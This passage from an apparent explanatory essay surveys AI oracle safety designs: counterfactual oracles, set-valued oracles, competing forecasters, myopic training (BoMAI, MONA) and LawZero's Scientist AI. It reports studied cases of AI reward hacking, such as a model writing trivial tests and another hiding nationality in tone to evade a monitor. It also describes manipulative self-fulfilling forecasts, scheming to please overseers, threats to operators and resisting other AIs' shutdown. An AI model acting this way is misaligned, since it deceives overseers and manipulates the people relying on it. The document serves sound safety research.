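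Hudson describes several ways in which a model could learn to manipulate people even if it was trained only on past events, which its forecasts could not have affected. The model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn to get good scores on historical data and then keep seeking them in a setting where its forecasts can influence the outcome. Or companies might keep the models whose forecasts tend to come true, which would favour models that make self-fulfilling forecasts even if no model planned anything. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training in which the effects of releasing a prediction never act as a reward signal.

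### Paying only when nobody reads the answer

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke keeps the ordinary score but changes when the system receives it:

1. The oracle writes its forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether there is an erasure event. Here the chance is 1 per cent.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the system down with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast.
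4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. A program waits ninety days, looks up whether the bank failed, and rewards the system for accuracy.

The reward is *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S*, the accuracy score, is 1 minus the squared error. A reward is therefore possible only when nobody reads the forecast. An unread forecast of 98 per cent can't cause a run, so the bank's chance of failure stays at 10 per cent in those cases.

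| Forecast | Expected error if people read it | Expected error if nobody reads it | Expected reward at 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0091 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.0014 |

The honest forecast now has an expected reward over six times that of the harmful one, and no other forecast has a higher one. The erasure rate multiplies every forecast's expected reward by the same factor, so an oracle that maximises its expected reward would give the same answer even if erasures happened only one time in a million.

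Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain the design with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people act on what they read. Another runs from the world to the reward, because events determine whether the answer was right. A third runs directly from the answer to the reward. They prove that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. To act on the incentive, the system also needs a chain from its answer to that thing, and an ordinary oracle has both chains.

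When people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, its reward is zero whatever happens. When the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the reward depends on what happens in the world, but the answer doesn't affect that. The system doesn't know which case it is in when it writes its answer, and it can't gain reward by influencing people in either case. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the same idea as two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the reward depends only on the other, where nobody reads it.

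The argument holds only if the diagram is accurate. If the answer can affect the program that scores it, for instance by exploiting a software fault, the diagram is missing an arrow and the oracle can earn its reward by cheating. The answer must also have no effect on the random draw, because the oracle is rewarded only after an erasure and would gain by causing more of them.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies similar reasoning to AI systems in general. The system uses machine learning to build a model of a world that differs by design from the real one. It works out the best action in that altered world and then performs it in the real one. Holtman uses this method to design an emergency stop button and a counterfactual oracle. For the bank forecast, nobody in the altered world would read the answer. The method suits a system whose designers can edit its world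 model separately from the rest of it, which they can't do with current language models.

### What erasures cost

With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, only one question in a hundred produces a training signal. A regulator who asks about one bank each month would wait more than eight years, on average, for the first signal. If it asks about 500 banks and draws separately for each, it will erase about 60 of its 6,000 forecasts a year. But people will still read the forecasts for the other banks, and an alarming one could start a panic that spreads to a bank whose forecast was erased. The oracle could then earn a reward by causing that panic. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions to share one erasure event, with the scores added together. Doing this for all 500 banks removes the incentive to cause a panic, but the regulator then gets only one erasure every eight years or so, each with 500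 scores. It can raise the erasure rate only by giving up more answers.

An erased forecast also shouldn't be replaced by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects this, it will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and the two oracles can together influence events.

The method works only for questions that a program can score without anyone acting on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people still test the treatment when the answer has been erased and nobody has read it. The problem is worse for the AI company. If it asks how to align a stronger AI and the answer is erased, nobody can try the method, so there is no result to look up.

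Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle may make forecasts that are wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, each company made its normal profit. If people read the forecast, the company made 70 per cent of its normal profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error after erasures fell to zero, but its error on forecasts that people read did not. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the network learned to forecast 6, but the company made 7.8 when people read that forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

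Whether this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A regulator deciding whether to step in wants to know what will happen if it doesn't, which is roughly what a forecast of the bank's future without a warning describes. But an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn gets the wrong figure from this kind of forecast.

Like the low-bandwidth oracle, this design is safe only if the system has no goals beyond the reward from its own episode. If it has longer-term goals, this design is more dangerous than the low-bandwidth one, because nothing limits how much information its answers can contain.

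### When several forecasts would come true

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". People who ask an oracle a question know they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't is about a situation they were never in. He thinks influence is the reason for consulting an oracle. He worries instead that several answers may be self-consistent, meaning that each would come true if announced, and that the oracle then has to choose between them.

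In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction can exist even though people react to it. For a single probability, the argument can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the event's resulting probability on the vertical axis. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the resulting probability, the curve must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal and so the forecast is correct. This can happen at more than one point, so more than one forecast may be correct.

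Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. A forecast of 10, 80 or 90 per cent would each prove accurate if the oracle gave it. An oracle that picks one of them decides the company's future, and a capable system could learn to pick whichever suits it. Heitzig therefore wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities, which a rule determines in advance.

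Heitzig sets two conditions on the announced set. If the founder narrows it down and acts on any part of it, the resulting chance of success must still be in the announced set. The set must also contain only chances that could come about in this way. It would be too weak to require only that the actual chance be in the set. Both "10 per cent" and "90 per cent" meet that requirement, so the oracle could again choose between them. "Anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent" also meets it but is useless.

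Many sets may pass this test, but a theorem by the mathematicians Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that there is always a smallest one, which Heitzig calls the least fixed point. One procedure for finding it starts with an empty set, as if the oracle had declined to answer, and adds the chance of success that would follow. It then adds the chance that would follow from announcing each part of the set, and repeats this until no new values appear. In some cases this takes infinitely many steps, and the set needs its limiting values as well. The procedure only adds values that every acceptable set must contain, so it never adds a value that isn't in the smallest one.

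The calculation is easier if the answer has to be a single unbroken range. Suppose that the start-up has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle says nothing. With Heitzig's formula for how people react to a single number, it goes like this:

1. The range starts as 40 per cent alone.
2. Announcing 40 per cent is slightly discouraging and would lower the chance to 31 per cent, so the range becomes 31 to 40.
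3. Announcing 31 per cent would lower it to 23, so the range becomes 23 to 40.
4. The next values are 17, 14, 12 and 11 per cent, and they get closer and closer to 10.
5. Announcing 10 per cent would leave the chance at 10, so the range stops growing. The oracle reports "10 to 40 per cent".

Heitzig proves that, under two conditions, the answer runs from the no-answer baseline to the self-consistent forecast that this process approaches. A higher forecast must never lower the chance of success, and announcing a range must never cause a reaction outside those that its individual numbers would cause. The range leaves out 80 and 90 per cent because the process never reaches them when it starts at 40. For the bank, the baseline is 10 per cent and announcing it changes nothing, so the range is just 10 per cent, the same as the counterfactual oracle's answer.

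Heitzig's own worked example breaks the second condition. He assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success back towards 40 per cent. If the forecast does not have to be an unbroken range, the smallest set runs from 10 to about 26 per cent, with scattered values up to 40, which would be hard to explain to an investor. He also offers a more even-handed rule that includes every self-consistent forecast, which gives 10 to 90 per cent. If the founder heard that range, her chance of success would be about 41 per cent.

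Heitzig's rule removes the choice between self-fulfilling answers, but it requires an estimate of what would happen after each answer the oracle might give. People see only what follows the answer it gives, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the other outcomes. If an AI system with hidden goals supplied the estimates, it could shift the final range by misreporting a few reactions that nobody will ever check. The method also requires a detailed model of how readers respond, which people building a box for the system would prefer it not to have.

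### A separate forecast for each response

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Suppose the bank has a 60 per cent chance of failing without a rescue and a 5 per cent chance with one, and the regulator rescues any bank whose forecast is above 50 per cent. A forecast above 50 per cent leads to a rescue, so the real chance is 5 per cent, while any other forecast leads to no rescue, so the real chance is 60 per cent.

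The regulator can avoid this by asking for both numbers, one for each response. A forecast of "60 per cent without a rescue and 5 per cent with one" is correct whatever the regulator does next. Boeken and colleagues prove that people who know only which things affect which can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the responses it covers, and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. So the regulator has to keep both numbers private. If depositors see them and panic, the forecast affects the outcome in a way that neither number takes into account.

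But a system that makes such forecasts can earn a better score by influencing which response the regulator chooses. An example from Hudson can be applied to two rescue plans. Plan A gives the bank a 50 per cent chance of survival, and plan B gives it 25 per cent. If the system is honest, the regulator chooses plan A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the system claims that plan A offers only a 20 per cent chance, the regulator chooses plan B. The forecast for plan B is correct and has an expected error of 0.19, so the system gets a better score by lying. Nobody discovers the lie, because plan A is never tried. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that, with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

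Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and reward each for its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering the regulator towards a more predictable plan then earns nothing, because it improves both forecasters' accuracy equally. For each plan, the regulator believes the more favourable forecast. Suppose one forecaster still claims that plan A offers a 20 per cent chance and the other gives the true figure of 50 per cent. The regulator chooses plan A. The honest forecaster's expected error is 0.25 and the liar's is 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and the liar loses 0.09.

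Hudson proves that when neither forecaster can do better by changing its own answers, the regulator chooses the best plan and both forecasts for that plan are honest. Forecasts for the other plans may still be wrong. He also shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition works, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. He designed the training to reward ordinary forecasters for influencing the choice. They became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but less accurate about actions in general. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving early. With competing forecasters, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation from models that had already learned it. The incentive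 works in this toy setting, but he hasn't yet tried the method on real-world data.

The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves the case of unequal information for future work. Two copies of one model have nearly the same information, but they may also share a hidden goal. If both falsely claim that plan A offers a 20 per cent chance, the regulator chooses plan B and each forecaster scores zero, just as if both had been honest. Either could score higher by being honest, but copies that care more about the outcome than about their scores have no reason to.

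The options also need to be specific. If the regulator asks only about "a rescue", the forecasts can still influence what kind of rescue it attempts. Hudson shows that the regulator can describe the options in much more detail with little extra work by repeatedly splitting the set of options in half and choosing the better half. A thousand plans take about ten comparisons.

If the regulator only needs to know the risk of doing nothing, it can use a counterfactual oracle and commit to ordinary supervision after every erasure. The oracle will then forecast what happens under ordinary supervision, and it can't increase its reward by influencing the regulator's choice. To get a forecast for a rescue in the same way, the regulator would have to carry out rescues after some erasures, whether or not the banks needed rescuing.

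## Limiting the system's goals to one session

The low-bandwidth oracle and the counterfactual oracle both require a system that has no goals beyond the reward for its current episode. Researchers call such a system myopic. An episode is one bounded session of work, and its reward is final once the session ends.

Suppose an oracle could persuade an engineer to plug in a network cable next Tuesday, and the cable would let it set its own reward. An oracle that pursues its total reward over many sessions would have a strong reason to try, but one whose only goal is the reward for tonight's session would not, because that reward will be final before Tuesday. This argument assumes that nothing the oracle changes in the outside world can affect its reward before the session ends, and that the oracle pursues only that reward.

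### A sealed room with an operator inside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent to meet both conditions. They call it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, with a person called the operator inside. A session goes like this:

1. The operator starts the episode, and the door locks.
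2. BoMAI prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave early, BoMAI gets zero for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
4. The operator leaves and may act on what BoMAI wrote. The next episode begins when an operator comes back and starts it.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who leaves after BoMAI has received all its rewards for that episode. Power over the outside world would therefore come too late to increase those rewards. Cohen and his co-authors present this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

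The room has to be very well sealed. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a longer version of the paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a Faraday cage on the outside to block radio signals. They think a large company could afford it. The operator is there because some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, need a person to judge the result, and not as a safety measure. A program could give the rewards for simpler tasks.

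### What BoMAI has to learn

BoMAI has to learn from experience that the outside world is useless to it. It learns using world models, which are programs that predict what the operator will type, and what reward will follow, after any text that BoMAI might print. BoMAI considers an enormous collection of these models, gives each one a starting weight, and raises the weights of those that predict well. At the start of each episode, it takes the model with the highest weight and uses it to plan how to get as much reward as possible in that episode.

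Accurate predictions alone don't make BoMAI safe. The rewards the operator types are stored in the computer's memory, so BoMAI might model the reward as either what the operator types or what the memory contains. Both models fit the past perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory.

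Cohen and his co-authors deal with this by penalising models for the memory they use during an episode. Each model may use unlimited memory between episodes, when it can compute everything that has changed outside. During an episode, every extra unit of memory multiplies the model's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs three more units than an otherwise equally simple one starts with a thousandth of its weight. This favours models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. An agent that plans with such a model expects to gain nothing by interfering outside.

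BoMAI also has to try new things to learn, which could be dangerous. It leaves this to a second person, the mentor, who takes over for whole episodes and chooses what BoMAI prints. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to ask for one. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its requests become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, because no person learns everything their observations could teach them.

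### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if the rewards in an episode do not depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode have changed. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on benign models for good approaches 1. This is the sense in which BoMAI is "unambitious" in the limit. The proof makes three assumptions:

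- The collection of world models includes a perfectly accurate one.
- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the perfectly accurate one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

To support the assumption about memory, Cohen and his co-authors compared programs that had done well on ten simulated control tasks, and found that larger tasks tended to need larger neural networks. They admit that this evidence is thin. Two of the tasks involve walking robots and are the same size by their measure, yet the network for one was four times as wide as the network for the other. The study also compares different tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room.

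A bigger limitation is that the theorem does not give the number of episodes BoMAI needs before its models are benign, and a single dangerous episode before then might be enough to cause a disaster. A harsher penalty strengthens the safety guarantee, but it also gives the accurate model less weight to start with. This weakens the guarantee about learning, because the bound on how often BoMAI consults its mentor is inversely proportional to that weight.

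Cohen and his co-authors argue informally that, in the early period, the mentor can easily teach BoMAI that rewards stop when the door opens, and that BoMAI should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge and never sees the outside directly. But a language model has read an enormous amount about the outside world before its first session, so it would have that knowledge before it learned that rewards stop when the door opens.

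Nobody can build BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world and a vast number of alternatives. Its inventors offer it as a theoretical starting point and hope that designers of practical systems can reuse the sealed room and the short episodes.

### Rewarding each step for its promise

Developers train practical systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as its immediate one. This is how systems learn to plan ahead, and also how they learn to set up a trick in one step that earns reward in a later one.

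Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training favours the action at step *i* that maximises

*r*ᵢ + the expected sum of all later rewards,

whereas MONA favours the action that maximises

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing how things turn out. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer.

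One of their experiments shows the difference well. A language model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. A second model grades the tests for correctness, and the reward for the code depends on how many of the tests it passes. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
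| One easy test, ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total is higher. MONA trains the first step by comparing only 0.9 with 0.8, so it favours the thorough tests even if nobody notices that the easy ones are part of a trick.

In the real experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model under ordinary training showed strong signs of this trick after about 500 training steps. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It received less training reward, but its code did better on good tests that neither model had seen.

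A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ordinary training produced a model that beat this limit without triggering the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants in a gloomier tone than Welsh ones and to use the tone when it made its decision. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

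The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with the other box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from data that Farquhar and his co-authors released. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that already cheated every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering how to cheat.

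### How much depends on the overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect player of the intended game. Real overseers make mistakes, and MONA's results depend partly on which mistakes they make. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, why the model in the programming experiment did not write easy tests, since easy tests can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was that the grading model gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If a grader gave both sets of tests in the table above 0.9, MONA would not favor either set, and the result would depend on what the model tended to write before training. Lindner expects real overseers to find the first step of most tricks at least slightly odd, which would be enough for MONA to discourage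 those tricks.

An overseer who looks at results can lead the system to relearn its tricks. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment, but this time they rewarded each summary according to the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The system soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again. They warn that even a prediction market could have the same effect. Traders might notice the hidden signal and bet that the summary would earn a high reward, and the overseer would then approve it without knowing why.

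Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad play. The best run had no cheating, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Training these agents for the full million steps would be more informative, because it would test whether cheating returns as their skill does.

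MONA's drawback is that a system cannot learn a good strategy if its steps do not look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn. Their experiments cannot measure this drawback, because they designed the environments so that the extra reward available to ordinary training came from cheating. In 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on that year's systems, whose tricks people could probably still detect and fix.

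### Goals that outlast the session

BoMAI is myopic because its algorithm calculates only the expected reward for the current episode. A trained neural network has no line of code that limits its goals in this way. Training on short sessions selects for behaviour that earns reward in those sessions, but a network could behave that way for many different reasons.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, describes three kinds of motive that training could favour equally. A system might seek the influence on its own future behaviour that comes from scoring well, or something close to it, such as reward. It might want that influence as a means to some further end, in which case researchers call it a schemer. Or it might have a mix of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the safety group Apollo Research,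 describes a system that explicitly reasons that it should please its overseers now to accomplish something else later.

Such a system might give the mathematician perfect proofs for a year, and its record would look exactly like that of a system whose goals really do end with each session. MONA can't rule this out either. Farquhar and colleagues say it removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create for multi-step tricks, but does not guarantee that a system won't attempt them. A model may already have acquired longer-term goals from other parts of its training. Short sessions are still worth having because they avoid rewarding a system for long-term scheming, but they don't justify dropping the other protections.

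### The person inside the session

A session limit also does not remove the system's incentive to use the session to influence whoever gives the reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI would try to be convincing, and that its answers would be correct only to the extent that the operator could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They do not regard this as dangerous. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can return for another session and ask for the best argument against the next proposed solution.

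That reply works only for faults that people can survive, and an AI company that uses a faulty alignment method to build a stronger system may not get a second session. BoMAI's indifference to the outside world helps, because it would have no reason to choose a flaw that serves some plan of its own. But it would also have no reason to avoid a disastrous flaw if the flawed answer was more persuasive.

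BoMAI might also threaten the operator with harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and his co-authors answer that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This seems right as long as the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, or is willing to discard the whole session.

With MONA, a system could still manipulate the overseer's prediction of the future. Filan raised an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. Suppose a system is writing a book and an overseer approves each paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the overseer imagines a bestseller and fails to see that it will be propaganda for AI, the approval rewards the first paragraph of a long-term plan that nobody would want, even though the system never has to look beyond the current paragraph. Lindner argued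 that a system has fewer ways to fool someone in one step than in ten, and that people can detect those ways more easily, but he did not claim that MONA prevents manipulation within a single step. When models in the programming experiment cheated within one step by writing code that listed the expected answers, a penalty for long code was enough to stop them.

### Work that does not fit into a session

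The mathematician's request fits easily into a session because the checker can return its result before the door opens. The regulator's request is harder to fit, since nobody knows for ninety days whether the bank has failed. If the session ends sooner, the reward has to depend on how plausible the operator finds the forecast. If it lasts the full ninety days and depositors learn of the forecast, any panic it causes falls within the session, and the system can gain reward from that panic. Myopia can't solve this problem, so the counterfactual oracle also needs erasure events.

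The AI company has to divide months of research into pieces that each fit in one session. A myopic system has no reason to leave clear notes for the next session, or to run a dull experiment now that will save time later, unless it is rewarded for doing so. The company can have an overseer reward the notes based on how useful they look, which is MONA's approach with each session treated as one step. The overseer then has to judge how promising each piece is, and in research that may be nearly as hard as doing the work.

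Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and small enough that the system could not do something unacceptable within one. In Camera Dropbox, agents that could plan further ahead solved the task more reliably, but also discovered the camera trick more often. When the researchers made the trick more complicated, agents could plan further ahead before they found it. A company that doesn't know what tricks are possible can't calculate how far ahead a system can safely plan this way, so it has to guess cautiously.

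Developers are under pressure to make tasks longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work over many steps, reports that a single reward at the end of a task becomes a sparser and noisier guide as the task grows, so researchers now put much of their effort into rewards for individual steps. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to develop these step rewards, which are half of what MONA needs. But the ordinary training in the MONA experiments also rewarded each step and still produced the tricks, because it let later rewards reinforce earlier steps. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, suggests that reward hacking may get worse in longer tasks and leaves those tasks to future work.

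The company could still let its researchers run the experiments that the system proposes and feed the results into the next session. It should set the reward for each proposal before anyone knows the results, and never revise it afterwards. Even then, overseers will gradually learn which kinds of proposal lead to impressive results and approve more of them. If some of those results come from a trick that nobody has spotted, the overseers will learn to reward the trick.

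## Training a predictor that has no goals

Short sessions give a system less to gain from scheming, but they can't remove a goal it already has. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train an oracle that never forms goals. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it, using a design he calls Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, a program that takes a statement in ordinary language and gives the probability that the statement is true.

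### Where unwanted goals come from

Bengio and colleagues blame two parts of the usual training of language models. Models first learn to imitate human text, and because people write with purposes, a model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Companies then reward the answers that people approve of, which teaches models to choose answers for their effects. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio pointed to models that had disobeyed instructions in order to keep other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but a human might do the same. He also said that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' current methods will fail.

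*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goals, and the range of actions open to a system. A box restricts only the actions. Scientist AI also restricts actions, but it is mainly meant to have no goals. Under the paper's definition, a system has goals if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a weather simulation has none.

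### How the Predictor learns

LawZero would train the Predictor on much the same text as a language model, but would first label every record as a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is a claim, recorded with its source and date. For example, "The Sun goes round the Earth" would be recorded as something Ptolemy wrote, which is true even though the statement itself is false. This step, which Bengio and his co-authors call contextualisation, allows the Predictor to learn from human writing without treating it as true or learning to continue it.

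The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that remains after someone starts with a general expectation and updates it on all the evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of banks like the regulator's fail within ninety days. The head of a sound bank announces that it is sound 95 per cent of the time, and the head of a failing bank does so 80 per cent of the time. After such an announcement, the chance of failure is

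0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 8.6 per cent.

The announcement has hardly changed the estimate. A language model that merely continued the text would probably add more reassurance.

In the full design, the starting expectation covers every possible causal model of the world and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer could do that calculation exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it.

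Most of the certain facts concern mathematics, software and laboratory science, but many important questions are about people. To connect the two, LawZero would add a second program, the Explainer, which proposes hidden causes for each record. When someone makes a claim, one of the proposed causes must be that the claim is true, and the Predictor must give that cause a probability. Training favours causes that account for many records at once. If the internet filled with posts saying the Earth is flat, the best explanation would still be that a group of people held a false belief.

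The Explainer in Fornasiere and his co-authors' design doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor evaluates whatever the Explainer proposes. They compare this to a proof system in which a reliable verifier checks an unreliable prover. The Explainer could still leave out the cause that matters most, and the answer would then depend on the Predictor's quick first estimate.

### Keeping consequences out of training

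Training is consequence-invariant if the effects of releasing a prediction never influence which predictor is selected. This rules out rewarding the Predictor when its released forecasts come true. It also rules out saving several versions and keeping the one that did best in use. LawZero can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier work on oracles assumed training on future accuracy, which gives a system an incentive to make the world easier to predict, for example by killing everyone.

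The Predictor still has to learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Its training includes questions of the form "if this answer were released, how likely would that event be?", and it treats the released answer as something set from outside. It gets no reward for bringing those effects about.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider swapping possible futures that were equally likely beforehand, while leaving the past unchanged. Training satisfies the rule if such a swap does not change how it updates the Predictor.

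One example is a counter that moves one step up or down a number line each turn. If the released forecast for an upward step is between 25 and 75 per cent, the chance of that step equals the forecast, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a hidden goal could bring the counter to +5 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the counter was below +5 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. A predictor that treats up and down as mirror images can't do that, because if it forecasts 75 per cent at +3, it has to forecast 25 per cent at −3, which makes the counter likely to move away from +5.

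The same predictor could, however, drive the counter to 0 from either side, because 0 is its own mirror image. So the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and his co-authors leave open. They also require only the training process to be symmetric. A half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors and fail the test.

### One request from start to finish

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a recipe would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and a 30 per cent chance of serious harm if the user sees that answer. The other numbers below are invented to fill in the calculation.

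1. The Explainer proposes hidden facts that would affect the result, such as "the second step destroys the compound". The Predictor gives this a probability of 40 per cent. It gives the recipe a 10 per cent chance of working if the statement is true and 85 per cent if it is false, so the average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 85 = 55 per cent.
2. The Scaffold, which is ordinary code that people can inspect, holds this answer back and asks the Predictor how likely harm is if the user sees it. The Predictor gives 30 per cent.
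3. The Scaffold asks how likely the same harm is if the user gets no answer. The Predictor gives 1 per cent.
4. The Scaffold compares the odds, which are 3 to 7 with the answer and 1 to 99 without it. Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. That is far over the limit, so the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction".

Steps 2 to 4 are the guardrail. Its designers choose which harms count and how large an increase to allow.

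The Scaffold also handles self-fulfilling forecasts. For the regulator's bank, forecasts of 10 and 98 per cent might both be self-fulfilling. Heitzig would report a set of probabilities in such a case, but Bengio and his co-authors let the Scaffold choose by an explicit rule that people have checked. If the rule is to choose the answer with the lowest predicted harm, the Scaffold picks 10 per cent.

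The guardrail uses the same Predictor to answer a different question, so it doesn't work if the Predictor has learned to understate harm. The main safety argument is about how likely that is.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. They prove that, at every step of training,

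chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, imagine randomly initializing an enormous number of neural networks and grouping them by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous network is at most one in a billion. With the same *R*, a *C* of a trillion raises the bound to 1, which offers no protection.

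The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 users. The guardrail might have to wrongly pass 100 harmful replies to each user, which makes 10,000 errors in total. If one network in a hundred makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share of networks that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

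The argument for a small *C* is that training never searches for dangerous networks. It rewards closeness to the posterior, so a harmful pattern of errors gets the same reward as a harmless one of the same size. Training could still favour dangerous networks by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards.

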